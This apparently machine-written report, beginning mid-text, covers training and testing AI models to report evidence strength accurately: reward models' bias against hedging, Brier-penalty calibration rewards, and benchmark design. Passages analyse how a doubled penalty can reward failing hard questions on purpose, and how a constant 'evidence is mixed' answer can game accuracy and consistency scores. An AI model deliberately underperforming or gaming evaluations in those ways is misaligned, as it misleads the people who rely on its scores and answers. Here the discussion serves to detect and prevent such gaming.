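The second sentence creates false balance, because large surveys agree on the average differences in stated preferences. The other sentences would fit any research findings.

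The graded answer follows the certainty grades:

"Men and women mostly want the same things in a partner, with some average differences. In surveys across dozens of countries, both put kindness, intelligence and health ahead of looks or money. Women ask for slightly better financial prospects than men do, and men ask for slightly better looks. If you compared a random woman with a random man, the woman would want a richer partner than the man would about 58% of the time. The difference in sex drive is bigger, with a random man reporting a stronger one than a random woman about two times in three. When people meet, looks probably matter about as much to women as to men, and so do earning prospects. Evolution and social roles may both help explain the differences, but the evidence is weak because both theories predict many of the same results."

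| Phrase | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| "Mostly they want the same things" | Answers the question directly. Both sexes rate the same three traits highest, and their ratings of each trait overlap by at least 88%. |
| "with some average differences" | Keeps the first clause from suggesting that there are no differences. "Average" makes clear that the claim is not about every man or woman. |
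| "In surveys across dozens of countries" | Gives the scope and shows that the evidence is what people say. "In every culture" would be too broad. |
| "Women ask for slightly better financial prospects than men do, and men ask for slightly better looks" | High certainty, so there is no "probably". "Slightly" describes the size, and the same wording for both sexes avoids making one preference sound worse than the other. |
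| "about 58% of the time" | Converts d = 0.30 into a comparison that readers can picture. Many pairs would give the same rating on a seven-point scale, and the conversion in effect splits those ties evenly. |
| "There is a bigger difference in sex drive" | Leaving out the largest difference would make the answer seem to play down unwelcome findings. |
| "reports a stronger one" | "Reports" is accurate because the studies rely on people's own answers. |
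| "about two times in three" | Covers both the original estimate (69%) and the adjusted one (65%). |
| "When people actually meet" | Separates attraction from stated preferences, which readers would otherwise assume are the same. |
| "probably affect men and women about equally" | "Probably" is the marker for moderate certainty. "About" allows for the small differences that the studies can't rule out. |
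| "may both help explain the differences, but the evidence is weak because…" | The wording for low certainty, with a reason that a reader can check. It does not present either account as the winner. |

The answer leaves out casual sex because the user asked about a partner, and it leaves out the disease claim because few users would think of it. If the user asks for something shorter, the assistant could write: "Men and women mostly want the same things. On average, women say they want slightly more money in a partner and men say they want slightly better looks, but money and looks probably affect both sexes about equally when people meet." This version drops the numbers, sex drive and causes, but keeps "on average", "say", "slightly" and "probably" because it would overclaim without them.

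## Training and testing models to report evidence strength

Instructions alone don't make a model's wording reliable. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep a source's degree of certainty, about four in ten of their rewrites still changed it. Developers may therefore have to train models to report evidence strength, but the usual training methods tend to reward confident wording however weak or strong the evidence is.

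### How ordinary training raises expressed confidence

Most chat models go through preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people reject answers for hedging, the chat model learns to leave hedges out.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of 2023 models' overconfidence to training on human ratings, and found that the raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models systematically favoured answers with a high confidence score attached.

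Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard ranking, by adding an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

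Fein and colleagues partly fixed this by finding the pattern of internal activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones and removing it. The reward models then tended to favour plain answers on questions they judged correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. But these hedges expressed doubt about questions with known answers, so the fix may not carry over to a sentence such as "the evidence is weak because the trials were short".

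Trying to correct one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalising long answers removes hedges, though it does not test this directly.

When training models on mathematics and factual questions, developers often give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so the model has no incentive to express doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges were still somewhat informative, since hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%).

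### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that stated confidence counts too. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = o − (q − o)²

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

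p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q = p. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.4275 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

The p² term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, an answer with a 70% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.49, while one with a 40% chance receives 0.16.

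The balance between the two terms matters because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained this way ended with almost no right answers.

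If the penalty is doubled while the reward for correctness stays the same, a model can also earn more reward by failing hard questions on purpose. The expected reward for an accurate report becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. On a reading task with some sources removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10%, compared with 21% when the reward ignored confidence. The same doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to zero on another. The formula shows when failing on purpose earns more reward, but not whether a particular model will learn to do it.

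Damani and colleagues greatly improved calibration with the original formula, with little loss of accuracy. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

| Questions | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reading task used in training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
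| Mathematics used in training | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets, after training on the reading task | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the reading task was 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty scored 0.09 even without that reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, however, the average gap between that model's confidence and its accuracy was still large, at 21 percentage points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

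Other researchers have adapted the approach. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a form of the Brier score in supervised training, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. A developer whose model overclaims could penalise overconfidence more heavily, but should check that the model does not start hedging well-supported claims.

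### Training the whole answer

A model can state an accurate percentage when asked and still write a misleading paragraph. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore based the reward on what a reader would conclude. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and ask the model for a paragraph on the topic.
2. Sample many paragraphs, have another model summarise them with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared, and train the model on the summaries.
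3. Have the model write new paragraphs, and give each one to a simulated reader who uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The model receives a reward of −0.22 if a reader assigns 80% probability to the right answer and −2.30 if the reader assigns it 10%, so training heavily penalizes paragraphs that confidently mislead. People who read the trained model's paragraphs made better-calibrated and at least about as accurate forecasts as people who read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy. The simulated tests gave similar results for biomedical questions and biographies, which were not in the training data.

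Band and colleagues' method suits evidence reporting because it could penalise a "may" that readers overlook. But they told readers to ignore what they already knew, which people with strong views about sex differences or social media may not do. Because readers interpret hedges differently, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a hedge as a spread of possible interpretations instead of a single probability. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to give a separate confidence score for each statement in a long answer, which would help when one paragraph contains both well-supported and poorly supported claims.

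### Rewriting individual claims

Another approach estimates confidence first and then changes the wording to match. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and estimated confidence from their consistency, much as Liu and Cohan did. They then expressed that confidence in words, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% and "certain" for over 90%, and trained the model on the reworded answers.

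The match between wording and consistency is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. For one model, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. The model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separated the two stages. They first trained models to give each sentence a numerical confidence, and gave extra reward when a model correctly judged how well its numbers matched its consistency. A different model then turned the numbers into words. On a refined version of the same scale, two models with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5. The small models still gave fewer right answers than either of the larger ones. Because the wording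 stage is separate, a developer could replace its list of hedges with the fixed sentences for each certainty grade without repeating the first stage.

Neither method can supply the grade, because a model that consistently repeats a textbook error would learn to describe that error as "certain". For contested findings, the number passed to the wording stage has to come from an assessment of the studies.

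A model can also make a claim vaguer instead of hedging it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, describes a system that does this. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the system most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. It widened this to a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, which is correct. The system decides how far to widen claims by testing them on questions with known answers, which gives a statistical limit on the error rate. Most contested findings have no known answer to test against, but the idea still helps. For example, a model should be more certain that growth-mindset programmes do not raise grades by much than it is of any exact figure. However, Jiang and colleagues found that answers became steadily less informative as they became vaguer.

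### Choosing a target when there is no settled answer

Someone has to decide what is correct before a reward can score correctness. Tan and colleagues assume that each answer is either right or wrong, which is reasonable for arithmetic but not for a claim like "social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression". For such claims, developers have four main substitutes for a known correct answer.

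| Target | Main advantage | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Later replications | A clear outcome that a Brier score can use | Favours claims that are simple and cheap to retest |
| Results of preregistered trials | Nobody knows the result in advance, and it includes a size | Covers only what researchers can randomise, usually over short periods |
| Expert panel grades | Can cover causes and trends that no single study could test | Repeats the panel's shared assumptions |
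| Systematic reviews | Often give a grade for each outcome, with reasons | Can repeat the flaws of the published literature and go out of date |

The choice of claims can matter a great deal. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from SCORE's replications, includes only claims that a single quantitative check could settle and for which the materials were available. Of its 39 claims, 20 had met the criteria for replication. A model trained on such claims would get little practice with disputes about causes or long-term trends. A model scored against replications and trial results is also rewarded for predicting those results even when they are biased.

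Panel grades come closer to what an assistant should report, but they are easy to look up. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to supply the missing confidence label for statements from IPCC reports. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly among four labels 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for people without expertise. Most models overestimated confidence, particularly for statements that the panel had graded low or medium. With search, Gemini reached 89.3%. The researchers conclude that access to information helps more than longer reasoning, which made the results worse. But the reports print the label at the end of each statement, so the model may have found the label instead of the evidence.

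Fewer systematic reviews give certainty grades in social science than in medicine, which makes them harder to use for training and testing models. Careful graders also disagree, so evaluators should keep every grader's label instead of reducing them to one. Suppose that of ten graders, six call the evidence low certainty, three moderate and one very low. The model could state a probability for each grade, and under a proper scoring rule its average score across the ten labels would be best if it stated 60%, 30% and 10%. This scoring still rewards the model for predicting the graders' labels, even when the graders are wrong.

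Replications and trial results work best as targets for a model's forecasts, while panels and reviews work best for its grades of evidence strength. Developers should reserve at least one target for testing only, because a model can learn the quirks of any target it is rewarded for matching.

### What existing benchmarks cover

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Whether sets of papers give moderate or weak support to 96 conclusions | Social science, and pressure from users |
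| Lacombe and colleagues | Whether a model can supply experts' confidence labels | The wording of an answer, and the reasons for a grade |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether a model can carry out a replication and interpret it | How the model describes the claim to a user |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether wording matches the model's consistency | How well research supports the claim |

The first of these is the closest to evidence reporting, but it is a pilot. Two people agreed perfectly on the strength of evidence for the conclusions they both graded, but there were only 12 of these. The Center for Open Science is building a benchmark that compares how well models and expert teams predict replication outcomes that nobody has yet observed. That would prevent models from recalling the answers, but it would not show whether users understand a model's account of the evidence.

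### Designing a fuller test

A test could use 240 claims, with ten at each of the four certainty grades from each of six fields (psychology, economics, education, sociology, political science and public health). Some of the high-certainty claims should say that an effect is absent or tiny, so that a model that confuses strong evidence with a large effect will get them wrong. At least three people would grade each claim independently from the same set of studies and record the weaknesses in the evidence that decided the grade.

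Each claim would appear in several versions:

- **Paraphrases.** A neutral question, a casual one and one that takes the claim for granted should all receive the same grade.
- **Mirrored pairs.** Swapping the groups in an invented study should not change how much the model hedges.
- **Pressure.** One user insists that the claim is obviously true and another that it is pseudoscience. Neither offers evidence, so the grade should not move.
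- **New evidence.** A further user supplies a large, well-run study that contradicts the claim, and here the grade should usually change.

The last version is necessary because a model that never changes its answer would pass all the others.

The evaluators would then give three separate scores, including one for grade accuracy and one for wording. To score grade accuracy, they would compare the model's stated grade with the graders' labels. To score wording, they would ask people who have seen neither grade to read the answer and choose the grade it seems to convey. If the model grades the evidence as low but readers choose moderate, the wording makes the evidence sound stronger than the model's grade. If readers choose the same grade as the model but the graders disagree with both, the model has misjudged the evidence. A developer would need different training to fix each problem.

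To assess the reasons a model gives for its evidence grade, evaluators check whether the answer names a weakness that decided the grade and whether that weakness is real. They can also change the facts of an invented study to see whether the weakness the model names changes too.

With 60 claims at each of the four grades and accuracy around 60%, the average accuracy across grades would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Adding paraphrases would not shrink that margin much, because they test the same claims again.

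### Exposing "the evidence is mixed"

Suppose a developer draws 100 claims from real user questions, and the graders rate most of them as low certainty. One model always answers "the evidence is mixed", which readers take to mean low certainty. A second model tries to grade each claim. The results in this table are invented.

| Graders' label | Claims | Right, always "mixed" | Right, second model |
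|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Moderate | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Low | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| Very low | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Share of all claims | | 60% | 58% |
| Average of the four grades' rates | | 25% | 61% |

The model that ignores the evidence scores higher on the share of all claims graded correctly. Averaging accuracy across the grades reveals the problem, because any constant answer would score 25%. Fu and colleagues' data show the same pattern. Always answering "moderate" came close to Kimi-K2.6 on the share of labels matched. But on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both labels equal weight, the constant answer scored 0.39 and Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.62.

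Partial credit for near misses would make always answering "low" look better than random guessing. If a test has equal numbers of claims at each grade, always answering "low" is off by an average of one grade, while random guessing is off by 1.25. Evaluators who give partial credit should therefore report the score for always answering "low" beside the model's score.

The model that always outputs "mixed" would also score perfectly on consistency across paraphrases, mirrored pairs and user pressure. Adding those scores to grade accuracy could put it ahead again, so the developer should count them only for models that reach a minimum grade accuracy. The "mixed" model would score zero on the other two checks, because it identifies no weakness in any study and doesn't change its answer when a user supplies strong new evidence.
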